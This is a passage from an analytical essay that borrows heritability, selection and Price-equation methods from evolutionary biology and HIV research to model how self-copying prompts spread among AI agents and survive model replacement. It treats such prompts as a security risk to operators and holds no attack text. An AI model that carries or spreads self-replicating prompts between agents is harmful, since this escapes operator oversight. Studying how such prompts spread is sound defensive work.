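With only one run per pair, the first line is missing and the second becomes V_pair + V_noise, which no calculation can separate into its two parts. For example, single runs might give J a score of 5 in X and 1 in Y, and K a score of 1 in X and 5 in Y. If each pair would produce the same score every time, the prompts have opposite strengths. But if every pair gives 1 or 5 with equal probability, the prompts are identical, and there is still a 1 in 16 chance of getting these four scores. A few more runs of each pair would distinguish the two cases.

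A single run per pair is enough to estimate heritability, because V_pair and V_noise appear in the formula only as part of the total. Repeated runs help show whether a low value is due to chance or pairing. In a network with only one host type, heritability will stay low if chance is responsible but may rise sharply if pairing is, as it did for J and K when all the hosts were X.

Some published heritabilities do not separate the terms this way. *Regulation of sedimentation rate shapes the evolution of multicellularity*, a study of a single-celled relative of animals, estimated chance variance from repeated measurements of each combination of genotype and environment, and counted all the remaining variance as heritable. The resulting heritability was above 95 per cent for every trait. This calculation shows how repeatable the measurements are under controlled conditions. Applied to the rank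 reversal table, it would give 100 per cent for any host mix.

The crossed design also produces a table of averages for each pair, which is more useful than the four variances because we can use it to recalculate heritability for another mix of the same hosts without repeating the experiment. Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues did the same with yeast. They measured four genotypes, then simulated populations of 1,000 individuals in which each genotype's share ranged from 2.5 to 95 per cent, and calculated heritability for each population. We can use the table for an untested host type only to the extent that a prompt's effects on different models are correlated.

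### Do shares of variance measure causes?

Lewontin objected in 1974 that the analysis of variance does not measure how much each cause contributes, which is what people most want from it. He argued that counting bricks shows how much of a wall each of two bricklayers built, but if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick makes no sense. Copying is like the second case. Prompt P's three copies in host type A require both a text that the model acts on and a host with recipients to send it to, so there is no answer to how many of the three are due to the wording.

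Analysing variation seems to get around this by dividing up differences instead of the outcome itself. Lewontin replied that it substitutes a different object of study. Small tables of copies illustrate two of his several reasons. Suppose J leaves five copies in X and three in Y, while K leaves one in X and three in Y. With equal numbers of hosts, V_prompt is 1, V_host is 0 and V_pair is 1, so heritability is 0.5. Heritability was also 0.5 in the additive case, but there J left two more copies than K in both host types. Here J leaves four more than K in X and the same number in Y. The same heritability can therefore come from different relations between prompts and hosts.

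The second problem is that the variance shares alone are not enough to predict what happens when a source of variation is removed. In this table, making all the hosts alike changes the total variance even though V_host is zero. The total is 2 with mixed hosts. It doubles to 4 if the operator converts every host to type X, where J and K differ most, and falls to zero if every host becomes type Y.

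Lewontin allowed an exception for additive effects, because differences between genotypes are then the same in every environment and the analysis does describe how the causes work. He warned that finding little interaction does not justify assuming additivity, since a study with a narrow range of environments will tend to miss interaction. An experiment that tested prompts only on documentation agents would have the same weakness. Lewontin preferred to study the reaction norm itself. This is rarely possible for people, because nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments, but the crossed design provides the reaction norm directly for prompts.

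Philosophers still disagree about how broadly the objection applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a consensus among philosophers of biology that heritability analyses are misleading about the genetic causes of human traits, though it lists several dissenters. Northcott extends Lewontin's case and argues that the analysis of variance is the wrong tool for measuring the strength of causes. Egeland defends a more modest use of heritability, treating a value above zero as evidence that genetic differences are at least part of the cause.

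Bourrat accepts that an estimate from one population generally does not carry over to another, but he considers it causal within its own population. A cause can make a difference under some background conditions and none under others. In *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, he treats this dependence on local conditions as a question of how stable the causal relation is. This seems right for J and K in the rank reversal table. Where all the hosts are X, replacing K with J produces four more copies, but it would be a mistake to expect the same in Y.

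### What the shares can predict

Lewontin himself considered the analysis of variance a legitimate way to predict how fast selection changes a population. He thought such predictions were of little practical interest for humans, whose genes change far more slowly than their societies, and he pointed out that they require separating additive from other genetic effects. Neither reservation matters much for prompts, because a text can go through many rounds of copying before anybody changes the hosts, and exact copying makes the separation unnecessary.

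The prediction uses the *breeder's equation*, which Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues give for asexual populations as

R = H² × S

Here H² is heritability. S, the *selection differential*, is how far the parents' average lies above the whole population's, counting each parent once per offspring. R, the *response*, is how far the next generation's average rises. Water fleas, which can reproduce as clones, provide an example. In *Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria*, researchers chose roughly the largest and smallest tenth of the clones from each population and measured them again. The chosen groups kept between 30 and 85 per cent of their original distance from the average.

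We can check the equation on the rank reversal table with three quarters of the hosts X. Half of all runs produce five copies and half produce one, so the average is 3. Out of every six copies, five have a parent that left five copies and one has a parent that left one, so the parents' weighted average is 26/6, or about 4.33. Subtracting the overall average of 3 gives an S of about 1.33, and multiplying by the heritability of 0.25 gives a response of 0.33. A direct count gives the same response if the copies land at random in the same mix of hosts. J averages four copies and K two, so J's share of the population rises from a half to two thirds, and average copying success rises from 3 to 3.33.

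When the trait is copying success itself, the equation reduces to R = V_prompt / overall mean. Chance variance cancels out because it lowers heritability and raises S by the same factor. Noisy copying therefore does not slow the average response in a large population, although it makes it harder to identify the better prompt from a few runs.

The prediction holds for one round, and then the variances must be recalculated. Once J makes up two thirds of the prompts, V_prompt has fallen from 1 to 0.89, and the next response is 0.27 instead of 0.33. V_host has risen from zero to 0.33 although no host has changed, because X hosts suit the more common prompt and so now copy more on average. If the operator then replaced enough X hosts to make the host mix even, V_prompt would be zero and J would stop gaining on K.

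## What a copy inherits when it lands in another host

The forecast for J and K was based on copies scattering at random over the whole mix of hosts. In many networks, though, a copy is more likely to land in a host like its parent's. An agent that can message only its own team passes a note to hosts much like itself, and a note that an agent keeps in its own memory is read by the same model in the next session. *Host persistence*, written f, is the probability that a copy stays with its parent's host type. Otherwise, its host is drawn at random from the whole mix and may be the same type by chance. If X and Y are equally common and f is 0.5, three quarters of the copies land in their parent's host type: half because they stay, and another quarter by chance.

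We can estimate f from a log of which host passed each copy to which. If s is the share of copies that landed in their parent's host type, and s₀ is the share that would have done so by chance, then f = (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀). Using a single value is a simplification, because some host types may pass copies to their own type more often than others do. f describes the network rather than the text, unless a prompt carries its host's settings with it.

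### How closely copies resemble their parents

Godfrey-Smith's second measure of heritability is the slope of the line that best predicts the offspring's value from the parent's. For prompts, a slope of 1 means that if one parent leaves two more copies than another, its copies also leave two more each, on average. A slope of 0 means that a parent's count does not help predict its copies' counts.

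The slope follows from the four effects in the analysis of variance. Write the copying success of one prompt in one host as

parent's success = m + a + h + d + e

where m is the overall mean, a the prompt effect, h the host effect, d the pairing effect and e chance. An exact copy always keeps a. With probability f it meets the same host type, and then it gets h and d as well. In a randomly drawn host, the host and pairing effects average out to zero. Chance starts afresh wherever the copy lands. So

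copy's expected success = m + a + f(h + d)

The slope is the covariance of these two quantities divided by the variance of the parents' success. A covariance is the average product of two quantities' distances from their means. Because the effects are uncorrelated, products of different effects average to zero, and an effect contributes only where it meets itself: a × a averages to V_prompt, h × fh to fV_host, and d × fd to fV_pair. Counting each parent once, this gives

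slope = [V_prompt + f(V_host + V_pair)] / V_total

V_noise is only in the denominator, since a lucky run does nothing for the copies it produces.

In the rank reversal table, where J leaves five copies in X and one in Y and K does the reverse, equal numbers of hosts make V_pair 4 and everything else zero. The slope is then simply f:

| Host persistence (f) | Copies' average if the parent left 5 | Copies' average if the parent left 1 | Slope |
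|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, three quarters of the copies land in the parent's host type and leave five copies each, as their parent did. The other quarter leave one each, so the average is four.

If copies scatter at random, the slope equals the heritability of fitness. As f rises, the slope also includes a growing share of the host and pairing variance, and at f = 1 it excludes only the variance due to chance.

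### Resemblance that comes from the host

The host term and the pairing term both grow with f, but only the pairing term reflects a real difference between texts, and it passes to copies only as far as the host type recurs. The host term can arise even when the texts are identical. Suppose J and K were identical, and each left four copies when its host was X and two when its host was Y. If every copy stayed with its parent's host type, the copies of successful parents would be successful and the slope would be 1. Selecting the texts with the best record would still bring no gain in a new network, because the texts don't differ.

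Stopher, Walling and colleagues (2012) point out in *Shared Spatial Effects on Quantitative Genetic Parameters* that related animals in the wild share their surroundings as well as their genes. When they accounted for shared space and overlapping home ranges among red deer, their estimates of heritability fell. *A meta‐analysis on the heritability of vertebrate telomere length* compares methods across many studies of telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes. Parent–offspring slopes and sibling correlations gave the highest estimates on average, and methods based on twins or genetic markers gave significantly lower ones. Families exposed to the same pollution, for example, show similar telomere shortening, and a simple correlation includes this shared effect in the heritability estimate.

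The standard remedy is *cross-fostering*, in which researchers move young animals to other parents. The equivalent for prompts is to install the copies in randomly chosen hosts, which sets f to zero. But this also removes the pairing term, which a researcher may want to keep. Another option is to subtract each host type's average from the success of every parent and copy in that type before fitting the line. The slope then becomes (V_prompt + fV_pair) / (V_prompt + V_pair + V_noise), with no contribution from prolific hosts.

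### Copies that change on the way

So far every copy has been exact. Suppose instead that a share u of copies lose whatever was distinctive about their parent's wording and do no better or worse than an average prompt. The slope becomes

[(1 − u)(V_prompt + fV_pair) + fV_host] / V_total

The loss shrinks the prompt and pairing terms but not the host term, because a garbled copy in a prolific host still benefits from that host. In the additive table, where V_prompt and V_host are both 1, a loss rate of 0.2 lowers the slope at f = 0.5 from 0.75 to 0.65. In a network where hosts copy inaccurately and persistence is high, most of the remaining resemblance could come from the hosts.

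### Parents with no copies

A prompt that leaves no copies has no offspring to measure, so it drops out of any regression of copies on parents, which can distort the slope badly. Suppose one prompt leaves four copies in host type X and another leaves two, but neither leaves any in an equally common host type that has no tool for sending. Copies land at random, so the first prompt's copies leave two each on average and the second's leave one. V_prompt is 0.25, V_host is 2.25 and V_pair is 0.25, so the true slope is 0.25/2.75, or about 0.09.

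A log of successful copying contains only the parents that left four or two copies. A line through those points has a slope of (2 − 1)/(4 − 2), or 0.5. The log omits the half of the parents that left no copies, and with them nearly all the host variance.

Selecting parents by their own success can change the parent–offspring slope when the expected value for offspring isn't a linear function of the parent's value. *High Heritability Is Compatible with the Broad Distribution* argues that choosing HIV donors by the trait under study leaves the donor–recipient slope equal to the heritability. That reasoning works when the relationship is linear. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* says that geneticists usually assume linearity, and notes that litter size is one of the traits that clearly depart from the normal distribution behind that assumption. Counts of copies resemble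 litter sizes, but their many zeros add a further difficulty. In the example, new copies of the texts from parents that left zero, two and four copies would average 1.5, 1 and 2, respectively, which is far from linear.

A researcher who controls the network can get the missing data by manually installing in fresh hosts the prompts that left no copies. A researcher using data from someone else's network can at best report how many prompts left no copies and treat the slope as a description of the rest.

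### From resemblance to change

The slope describes how much copies resemble their parents. Forecasting how a population will change also requires an account of which parents leave the most copies. George Price, a chemist who later turned to evolutionary theory, found an equation that covers both. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is any trait with a numerical value, z̄ is its average, and w is a parent's *relative fitness*, its number of offspring divided by the population's average number. Δz is the offspring's value minus the parent's, and E means the average over all parents. The change in the average trait value is the sum of a *selection* term, which is positive if parents with high values have more offspring, and a *transmission* term, which measures any systematic difference between offspring and parents.

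Each parent counts in the next generation in proportion to its number of offspring, so the new average of z is E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the old average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Since w averages 1, E(wz) − E(z) equals E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the covariance of w and z.

The equation gives the same result as the earlier forecast for J and K, in which three quarters of the hosts were X and copies landed at random. If z is 1 for every copy of J and 0 for every copy of K, the mean of z is J's share of the population. The relative fitnesses of J and K are 4/3 and 2/3, so the covariance is ½ × 4/3 − ½, or 1/6. The transmission term is zero because exact copying leaves z unchanged. J's share therefore rises by 1/6, from 1/2 to 2/3.

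If z is copying success itself, exact copying no longer makes the transmission term vanish:

| Parent | Share of population | Copies left | Copies' average success | Difference (Δz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J in X | 3/8 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| J in Y | 1/8 | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| K in X | 3/8 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| K in Y | 1/8 | 5 | 2 | −3 |

The selection term is 1.33 and the transmission term is −1, which add up to the same rise of 0.33 that the breeder's equation gave. The parents that left five copies were all in hosts that suited them, but their copies landed in hosts of both types. If every copy landed in the same type of host as its parent, the last column would be all zeros and the average would rise by the full 1.33.

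That equation is a special case of Price's. If the copies' expected success follows a straight line with slope b, copies keep a fraction b of their parent's distance from the mean. The transmission term then cancels a fraction 1 − b of the selection differential S, which leaves

R = b × S

With random landing, b is simply the heritability. With persistence, the multiplier is the whole slope, including its host term.

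Price's equation follows from definitions, so it holds whatever happens and makes no forecast by itself. Critics have compared it to the footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that the remark is useful to a child who doesn't yet know what counts as winning. For prompts, the equation shows what to measure. The forecast comes from the added assumptions that copies are exact, that hosts keep behaving as they did, and that f is known.

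If the trait is something other than copying success, the breeder's equation also assumes that the trait causes differences in copying success. *The 'algebra of evolution'* (Hajduk, Walling and colleagues, 2020) uses data on 3,808 Australian superb fairy-wren nestlings from 26 breeding seasons. Heavier nestlings were more likely to survive to independence, and weight was partly heritable, so the breeder's equation would predict heavier nestlings in each generation. Earlier work had found no such change in the population. The standardised association between weight and survival was 0.108 for the birds' actual weights but −0.025, indistinguishable from zero, for the genetic part of weight. Hajduk and colleagues concluded that something other than weight caused the differences in survival, although weight and survival rose and fell together both within and between years.

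Suppose some hosts write long files and also reach many recipients. Prompts that end up in long files would then leave more copies. If those copies land in hosts at random, the next generation's files will be no longer than before, because file length and reach both came from the hosts. An observer could easily miss this and expect files to get longer as the prompts spread.

### When each host type keeps its own prompts

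Average success can also rise while neither prompt becomes more common. Take the rank reversal table with equal numbers of J, K, X and Y. Each prompt leaves three copies on average, so each keeps half of the population whatever the value of f. Persistence decides where the copies are:

| Host persistence (f) | J's overall share after one round | J's share of the prompts in X | Average copying success |
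|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 4.33 |

When f = 1, X hosts make five copies of J for every copy of K, and all the copies stay in X. Y hosts favor K by the same ratio, and their copies stay in Y. J therefore goes from half of the prompts in X to five sixths after one round and 25 out of 26 after two, but counting texts only across the whole network would show no selection.

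With partial persistence (f = 0.5), J's share in X levels off at about 71 per cent instead of continuing to rise, because some copies of K arrive from Y in every round. Selection can therefore be strong inside each host type even when heritability across the whole network is zero. An operator who runs only X hosts, and whose agents mostly message one another, faces a population that is nearly all J, so the network-wide average of three copies would underestimate both the copying there and the practical risk.

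### Specialists and generalists

J and K are specialists. Suppose a third prompt, G, is a generalist that leaves 2.5 copies in either host type. In an even mix with random landing, J and K each leave three copies on average, so G loses share to both. Persistence increases the specialists' advantage, because their copies collect in the hosts that suit them. Over many rounds, a specialist's copies would multiply by 3 per round with f = 0, by about 3.85 with f = 0.5, and by 5 with f = 1. A generalist would have to match those rates to keep its share.

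Richard Levins worked on this kind of question in the 1960s. *A strategy to what end?*, a study of his research programme, describes his 1968 book *Evolution in Changing Environments* as an exploration of how organisms respond when there is no single set of conditions to adapt to. *The problem of mediocre generalists* (Visher and Boots, 2020) recounts that Levins asked why every species isn't a flexible generalist, since environments vary everywhere, and answered that adapting to several environments must involve a trade-off. The effect of this trade-off depends partly on what he called *grain*. An environment is coarse-grained if an individual spends its whole life in one set of conditions but its offspring may meet another, and fine-grained if each individual meets all the conditions.

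A note in one agent's private memory has a single host, so its environment is coarse-grained. A note in a folder that agents of both types open is closer to the fine-grained case, and its success is a weighted average of its success with each type. *Evolutionary maintenance of genomic diversity within arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi* applies Levins's formula for this average, W = pw₁ + (1 − p)w₂, to fungi that grow on two plant species at once, where w₁ and w₂ are fitness on each plant and p is the share of contact with plant 1. If X agents do three quarters of the reading in the folder, every note with J's text leaves four copies and every note with K's text leaves two. All the variation is now between prompts, so heritability is 1 instead of the 0.25 it was when each note had a single host. J's share still rises from one half to two thirds, because a smaller selection differential cancels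 the increase in heritability.

For parasites with two host types, Visher and Boots report that models predict specialists when a generalist is less than half as fit on either host as that host's specialist. G is exactly at this threshold, with 2.5 copies against 5. Simple averaging gives the same threshold when specialists fail completely in the wrong host, since 5 and 0 average 2.5. But J makes one copy in Y, so G would need three copies to match J's average. Visher and Boots also report that more transmission between host types favours generalists even when generalism is costly, which agrees with the effect of lowering f.

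It is less certain that a prompt must copy less well in one host to copy well in another. Visher and Boots found that measured correlations between a virus's fitness on different hosts range from negative to positive. The theory allows a prompt that leaves five copies in both X and Y, and such a prompt would outcompete the others. Visher and Boots also describe a disadvantage for generalists that doesn't depend on a trade-off. A generalist lineage meets only one environment in each generation, so selection is slow to remove faults that matter only in the other. Exact copying protects a prompt from this, but in hosts that paraphrase, a clause that helps only in Y could disappear during consecutive rounds in X.

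Competition within each host type can keep both specialists in the population. *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment* (Frank, 2011) describes a model by Levene in which each location has its own population limit. For prompts, suppose hosts of each type send a fixed total of notes per round, X makes up three quarters of the hosts, and copies land at random. J's share rises from one half to two thirds in the first round, as before, but levels off at seven eighths instead of continuing towards 100 per cent. K then makes up an eighth of the prompts but supplies five twelfths of the notes from Y hosts, which is enough to maintain its share.

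### When all the hosts change together

The result changes if the hosts vary over time instead of side by side, with every host alternating between X in one round and Y in the next. J multiplies by 5 and then by 1, so after two rounds there are five copies for each original. G multiplies by 2.5 twice, which makes 6.25. The generalist, G, outgrows J even though J has the higher arithmetic mean, 3 against 2.5. After ten rounds, one copy of J has become 3,125 copies and one copy of G has become about 9,500.

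Growth multiplies from round to round, so the relevant average is the *geometric mean*, the constant growth factor that would produce the same total over all the rounds. Frank approximates it as the arithmetic mean minus the variance divided by twice the arithmetic mean. For J that is 3 − 4/6, or about 2.33, and the exact value is √5, or about 2.24. G's geometric mean is 2.5.

Frank warns that the idea of selection always favouring the highest geometric mean misleads as often as it helps. The result depends on whether copies of the same prompt have their good and bad rounds together. If a million copies of J land independently in an even mix of hosts, about half of them do well in each round, and the total grows by a steady factor of three. The variation hurts J as a whole only when the copies' results are correlated.

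In this example, only a strong correlation reverses the outcome. If the share of X hosts swings between 90 and 10 per cent, J averages 4.6 copies in one round and 1.4 in the next, for a product of 6.44, which is more than G's 6.25. If the share swings between 95 and 5 per cent, the product is 5.76 and J falls behind. A specialist can therefore keep its advantage if even a few hosts don't change with the rest.

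These figures also assume that old copies stop working once they have produced new ones. If every old copy stays active, each round's multiplier rises by one. Over two rounds, J grows by a factor of 6 × 2 = 12 and G by 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25, so G's lead shrinks from 25 per cent to 2 per cent. Text files can last a long time, so this correction could matter more for prompts than for most organisms.

Experiments with living things broadly support the idea that generalists do better in changing conditions. *Is dietary or microhabitat specialization associated with environmental heterogeneity in horned lizards* cites studies of viruses, bacteria, algae and insects in which variable environments produced generalists and constant ones produced specialists. The effect can be small. In *Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite*, parasites that had evolved in mixed or alternating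 hosts infected 63.5 per cent of hosts on average across four host lines, compared with 58.5 per cent for those that had evolved in a single line. The difference is about one and a half times its standard error, so it is weak evidence on its own.

### What happens when a model is replaced

Operators commonly replace the model behind an agent within months, which changes the host for every prompt the agent carries. When many agents run the same model and its developer withdraws it, they all change hosts at nearly the same time. This happened to spiral personas when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's chat interface. When operators upgrade on different dates, old and new hosts coexist for a while, and the population is closer to the mixed case, where the arithmetic mean of a prompt's fitness across hosts determines its growth.

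The pace of replacement matters as much as its extent. A copying round between agents may take minutes, so a prompt can go through many rounds before the model changes. Suppose the hosts are all X for ten rounds and then all Y for ten, and J and G start in equal numbers. J doubles relative to G each round in X, so after ten rounds it is 1,024 times as common. If the network has room for only 1,000 copies, about one copy of G is left, which could easily vanish by chance. G, the generalist, has the higher geometric mean, but this helps only if G survives until the hosts change. If it does, it gains on J by a factor of 2.5 per round in Y and ends the full cycle about nine times as common.

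In *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments*, McEnany and Good (2026) describe two extremes. If the environment changes faster than selection acts, a mutation's success depends on its geometric mean fitness across environments. If the environment changes more slowly than a mutation takes to spread through the whole population, success depends on fitness in the current environment. They then use mathematics and simulations to analyse the range between these extremes in large populations where many new mutations compete at once. In that range, a mutation with a strong trade-off could be 10 to 100 times as likely to take over as a generalist mutation with the same geometric mean. A lineage that grows quickly during a good period produces more new mutations, some of them useful, and keeps these when conditions worsen.

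Whether this specialist advantage extends to prompts depends on how hosts copy. Exact copying produces no new variants, so a burst of growth in X leaves J with more copies but no better ones. If hosts reword what they pass on, a widespread J produces many variants, one of which may suit the next host model. A prompt's temporary success under the current host model would then be more dangerous than its long-run average suggests. This effect requires a steady supply of rewordings that spread better than their parents, which is an assumption of the theoretical model.

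The supply of variants also affects whether a generalist appears. In *Tuning environmental timescales to evolve and maintain generalists* (2019), Sachdeva, Husain and colleagues simulated about 500 antibodies facing two versions of a virus in turn. Generalists were much rarer than specialists among the possible antibodies. Fast switching usually killed the population before a generalist arose, while slow switching gave generalists time to mutate back into specialists. An intermediate pace produced generalists more reliably than either, and starting slowly and then speeding up worked better still.

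In a related simulation with antibody sequences from an HIV patient, Sachdeva and colleagues found that switching between the two versions worked less well when their specialists were more alike. By analogy, a series of similar models would put little pressure on prompts to become general, while a series of very different models might wipe out most of the prompts. Because these results come from simulated antibodies, they can't be used to determine which model upgrade schedules would be safe or dangerous.

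When a new model replaces X, X doesn't return as it would if the hosts alternated. J's losses under Y will not be followed by another good period, and its future depends on how it does under later models. One complete failure ends the growth of a prompt whose old copies are no longer active, because growth multiplies across hosts and any product that includes a zero is zero. A specialist survives a replacement only if whatever made it work in the old model also works, at least a little, in the new one.

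## How biologists measure a trait that virus and patient produce together

The copying numbers for prompts J and K were invented. Biologists have spent about two decades estimating how much of a real trait of HIV infection passes from one patient to the next. They face the same difficulty, because the trait depends on both the virus and the patient.

The trait is *set-point viral load*. After HIV infection, the amount of virus in the blood rises quickly, drops steeply about a month later as immune cells start killing infected cells, and then stays fairly stable during the early years of chronic infection. According to *Phylogenetic estimation of the viral fitness landscape of HIV-1 set-point viral load*, this stable level varies between people from about 100 to 1,000,000 copies per millilitre. Researchers use its base-10 logarithm, so a difference of 1 means ten times as much virus. Without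 treatment, people with higher set points tend to develop AIDS sooner.

### A trait of the infection

A set point exists only when a virus has infected a person, and both the virus and the person clearly affect it. Bonhoeffer, Fraser and Leventhal (2015), in *High Heritability Is Compatible with the Broad Distribution*, mention people who had low viral loads after receiving a contaminated blood sample whose virus lacked a working *nef* gene. The most important known patient genes are the HLA genes, which code for proteins that display fragments of the virus on the surface of an infected cell, where immune cells can recognise them.

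In some patients, it is hard to attribute control of HIV to either the virus or the patient alone. Li, Dearlove and colleagues (2025), in *High peak viraemia followed by spontaneous HIV-1 control*, followed 11 East African women who kept their viral loads below 2,000 for over a year without treatment. The women's early viral loads peaked as high as other patients', so their viruses were not weak. None of the ten women with HLA results carried the variants best known for protection, but ten of the 11 had a virus of subtype A1 or a mixture containing it. Li and colleagues think the women's immune responses and favourable viral genotypes worked together.

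From the virus's side, heritability is the share of the variance in set-point viral load that comes from genetic differences between viruses. The patient's genes count as part of the environment. Bonhoeffer and colleagues also count any interaction between virus and patient as a factor that a virus can't transmit. For prompts, the same choice leaves V_pair out of the numerator. Blanquart, Wymant and colleagues (2017) call their estimate in *Viral genetic variation accounts for a third of variability in HIV-1 set-point* "broad-sense" only because it includes the effects of combinations of genes within the virus.

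### Comparing donors with the people they infected

The most direct method compares the viral loads of people who transmitted the virus (donors) with those of the people they infected (recipients). In *HIV-1 Transmitting Couples Have Similar Viral Load Set-Points in Rakai, Uganda*, Hollingsworth, Laeyendecker and colleagues (2010) drew couples from a study of more than 12,000 people and estimated the share of variance in viral load that lay between couples rather than within them. If donors' and recipients' loads are normally distributed with equal variance, this share equals the slope of a parent–offspring regression.

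| Couples | Share of variance | After adjustment for sex, age and other factors |
|---|---|---|
| 97 in which one partner probably infected the other | 16% | 23% |
| 29 of these with closely matching viruses | 27% | 37% |
| 15 with unrelated viruses | 12% | not given |

The similarity was stronger where the genetic evidence for transmission was stronger, as we would expect if the virus is responsible. But the unadjusted results for the first two groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The couples with unrelated viruses are a natural control group because they shared a household but not a virus. Their 12 per cent was not significant either, and 15 couples are too few to show whether shared surroundings matter.

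Partners may eat the same food, catch the same other infections and use the same clinic, which would make the virus look more influential than it is. The size of the initial dose could also link their viral loads, if donors with more virus pass on more and a larger dose raises the recipient's set point. Müller, Fraser and Herbeck (2011), in *A Strong Case for Viral Genetic Factors in HIV Virulence*, consider such a dose effect unlikely because most infections start from a single virus, and HIV multiplies so fast that even the largest dose would give it a head start of only a few days.

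Larger samples give similar figures. Blanquart and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 433 couples in sub-Saharan Africa that estimated heritability at 33 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 20 to 46). Baxter, Villabona-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling founder variant multiplicity of HIV-1 infection*, estimated 24 per cent (12 to 34) from 196 Swiss transmission pairs.

### Following the virus's family tree

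Known transmission pairs are scarce, so other researchers study every patient whose virus they can sequence. HIV mutates quickly enough that they can reconstruct the viruses' family tree from the sequences. If viral genes influence the set point, patients with closely related viruses should have similar viral loads.

The usual model splits each patient's load into a viral part, which changes gradually along the branches of the tree, and a non-viral part, which is independent for each patient. In the simplest version, the viral part drifts up or down at random, so the covariance between two patients' loads is proportional to the length of tree their viruses shared before separating. Hodcroft, Hadfield and colleagues (2014), in *The Contribution of Viral Genotype to Plasma Viral Set-Point in HIV Infection*, applied this model to 8,483 people in the UK and estimated heritability at 5.7 per cent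 (2.8 to 8.6). At the other extreme, *Phylogenetic Approach Reveals That Virus Genotype Largely Determines HIV Set-Point Viral Load* estimated it to be as high as 59 per cent in a Swiss group.

Under drift, the differences between viruses should keep growing, so viral loads should vary more at tips far from the tree's root than at tips near it. If the real loads vary by about the same amount everywhere, the model can fit them only by making the viral part small, which lowers the heritability estimate.

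Blanquart and colleagues therefore compared drift with a model that includes *stabilising selection*, a pull towards an intermediate value:

dv = α(θ − v)dt + σdB

Here v is the viral part of the load, θ is the value it is pulled towards, α is the strength of the pull, dt is a small step along the tree and σdB is a random change. If α is zero, v simply drifts. With a pull, the variance between viruses eventually levels off at σ²/2α. For subtype B, the most common type in Europe, the estimates were σ² = 3 and α = 8.5, which gives a viral variance of about 0.18. The non-viral variance was 0.35, so the virus accounts for about a third of the total variance (0.18/0.53). Simulations on the actual tree gave 31 per cent.

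Their data came from 2,028 people in five European countries whose approximate date of infection was known. For each person, the researchers took one blood sample from 6 to 24 months after infection, measured the viral load with a standardised test and sequenced the whole viral genome from the same sample. They also calculated the more traditional average of all the person's measurements in that period. The 1,581 people with subtype B gave these heritabilities:

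| Measure of viral load | Drift | Stabilising selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single standardised measurement | 17% (8–26) | 31% (15–43) |
| Average of several measurements | 13% (5–20) | 21% (10–36) |

Using all 2,028 people changed the headline figure only slightly, to 32 per cent.

Switching from the drift model to stabilising selection nearly doubles the estimate in the first row, although the two models fit the subtype B data almost equally well. Other evidence favours the higher figure. Stabilising selection fits better when all the subtypes are included, and patients whose viruses are nearest neighbours on the tree and genetically close have viral loads that correlate at about 0.3. Blanquart and colleagues also report that a newer analysis of 8,483 UK patients, the same number as in the study by Hodcroft and colleagues, put heritability at 25 per cent or more. The drift model is therefore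 probably a large part of why the 2014 figure was low.

Models of stabilising selection can also mislead. When Blanquart and colleagues added an artificial rise of 0.02 log units per year to everyone's viral load, the data seemed to favour this type of model much more strongly. A real rise of that kind might come from changes in testing or in other infections, but researchers using the model would attribute it to viral evolution.

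Averaging several measurements of viral load lowered heritability, although averaging several runs of a prompt raises it. The non-viral variance was about the same for both measures, but the viral variance was smaller for the average. HIV keeps evolving inside a patient, so an average over many months can cover several versions of the virus, while a single sample matches one viral load to one genome. An average would also cover several versions of a note that a host keeps editing in its memory, so a researcher should match each count of copies to the text the host held at the time.

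### Fitting both genomes together

The first two methods count the effects of the patient's genes as part of the variance that the virus doesn't explain. In *Estimating the Respective Contributions of Human and Viral Genetic Variation to HIV*, Bartha, McLaren and colleagues (2017) used genetic data from 541 patients in Switzerland and Canada and from their viruses. For each pair of patients, they calculated how closely related the viruses were and how similar the patients were at 33 variable positions in their HLA proteins. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much of the variance in viral load was associated with each kind of similarity.

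| Included in the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Virus only | 28.8% |
| HLA genes only | 8.4% |
| Both | 29.9% |

If the two contributions were separate, the last figure would be about 37 per cent. Bartha and colleagues attribute the gap to the virus adapting to its host. HLA proteins differ between people and display different fragments of the virus, so a mutation that hides a fragment from one person's immune system may do nothing in another's. Over the years, the virus accumulates mutations that reflect its host's HLA type. The viral sequence then captures most of what the HLA genes predict about viral load, so adding those genes to the model contributes little.

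These marks can be associated with viral load for two reasons, which the variance shares can't distinguish. An escape mutation might raise the load, which would be a real viral effect brought about by the patient's genes. Or the patient's HLA type might influence both the load and the mutation, so that the mutation only indicates the HLA type. Counting the second case as a viral effect would make the heritability estimate too high. Some escape mutations also revert slowly enough to be passed on from the previous patient, and these are inherited in the ordinary sense.

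The gap of about 7 points is weak evidence by itself because it is smaller than the stated uncertainty of the virus-only and combined estimates (11 and 12 points). Earlier studies, however, had linked particular viral mutations to particular HLA variants. Blanquart and colleagues removed known escape positions before building their tree, and got similar results when they included those positions.

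None of these models estimates how much variance comes from particular viruses suiting particular patients. Bartha and colleagues cite evidence that such pairing matters, since the set point depends on how well a strain is already adapted to its new host's HLA type. Baxter and colleagues caution that an interaction between HLA and viral genotype would violate their model's assumption that the two act independently. If a model attributes about 30 per cent of the variance to the virus, the other 70 per cent includes the effects of the patient, the pairing, surroundings, measurement error and chance.

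### Why the estimates disagree

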